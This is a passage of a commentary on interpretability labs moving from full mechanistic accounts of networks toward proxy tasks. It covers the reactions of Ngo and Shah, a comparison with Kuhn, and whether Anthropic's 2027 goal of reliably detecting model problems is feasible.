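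If the team had thought it was close to a complete account of a network, it would have had every reason to finish it, because such an account would be an excellent basis for both monitoring and investigation. Given the move, the team evidently doesn't expect one within the 6 to 18 months in which it hopes its new work will produce results.

We also shouldn't count the two moves as independent judgements, because the Google DeepMind post thanks Lindsey and several of his colleagues for comments and takes its leading example from their work. Other organisations have shown growing interest in what networks are made of. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire in 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. That is weak evidence too,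 since a company can want a start-up for its staff or its products. But anyone who treats the laboratories' choices as informed judgements should also count OpenAI's interest.

Some people who replied to Google DeepMind accepted its account of the past but disliked its proposed remedy. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone can plan a fundamental discovery by working backwards from its benefits. He pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest steps, which can also substantially reduce the risks from AI.

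Shah may be right about risk, but that would not answer Ngo's point about science, because a team can make models safer through a series of useful fixes that have little to do with one another. The post's partial answer is that a proxy task can be a new prediction made from an explanation. Such work would contribute to understanding as well as safety, whereas a better steering vector found by trial and error might contribute only to safety.

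Another commenter saw the change as a sign of maturity, and quoted Kuhn's remark that paradigms win by solving problems that researchers consider acute. The comparison is generous to the field, because Kuhn's scientists shared a theory that guided how they approached the next problem, whereas the Google DeepMind team recommends trying the simplest method, whether or not it involves looking inside the model. That is a sensible way to choose tools, but solving one problem this way may not help with the next.

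In 2025 Amodei had set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The new strategy could still achieve this, because detecting problems reliably doesn't require a full explanation of the network. It will be difficult to judge whether the goal has been met, because nobody knows how many problems a model has, and the problems researchers plant for auditing studies may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.
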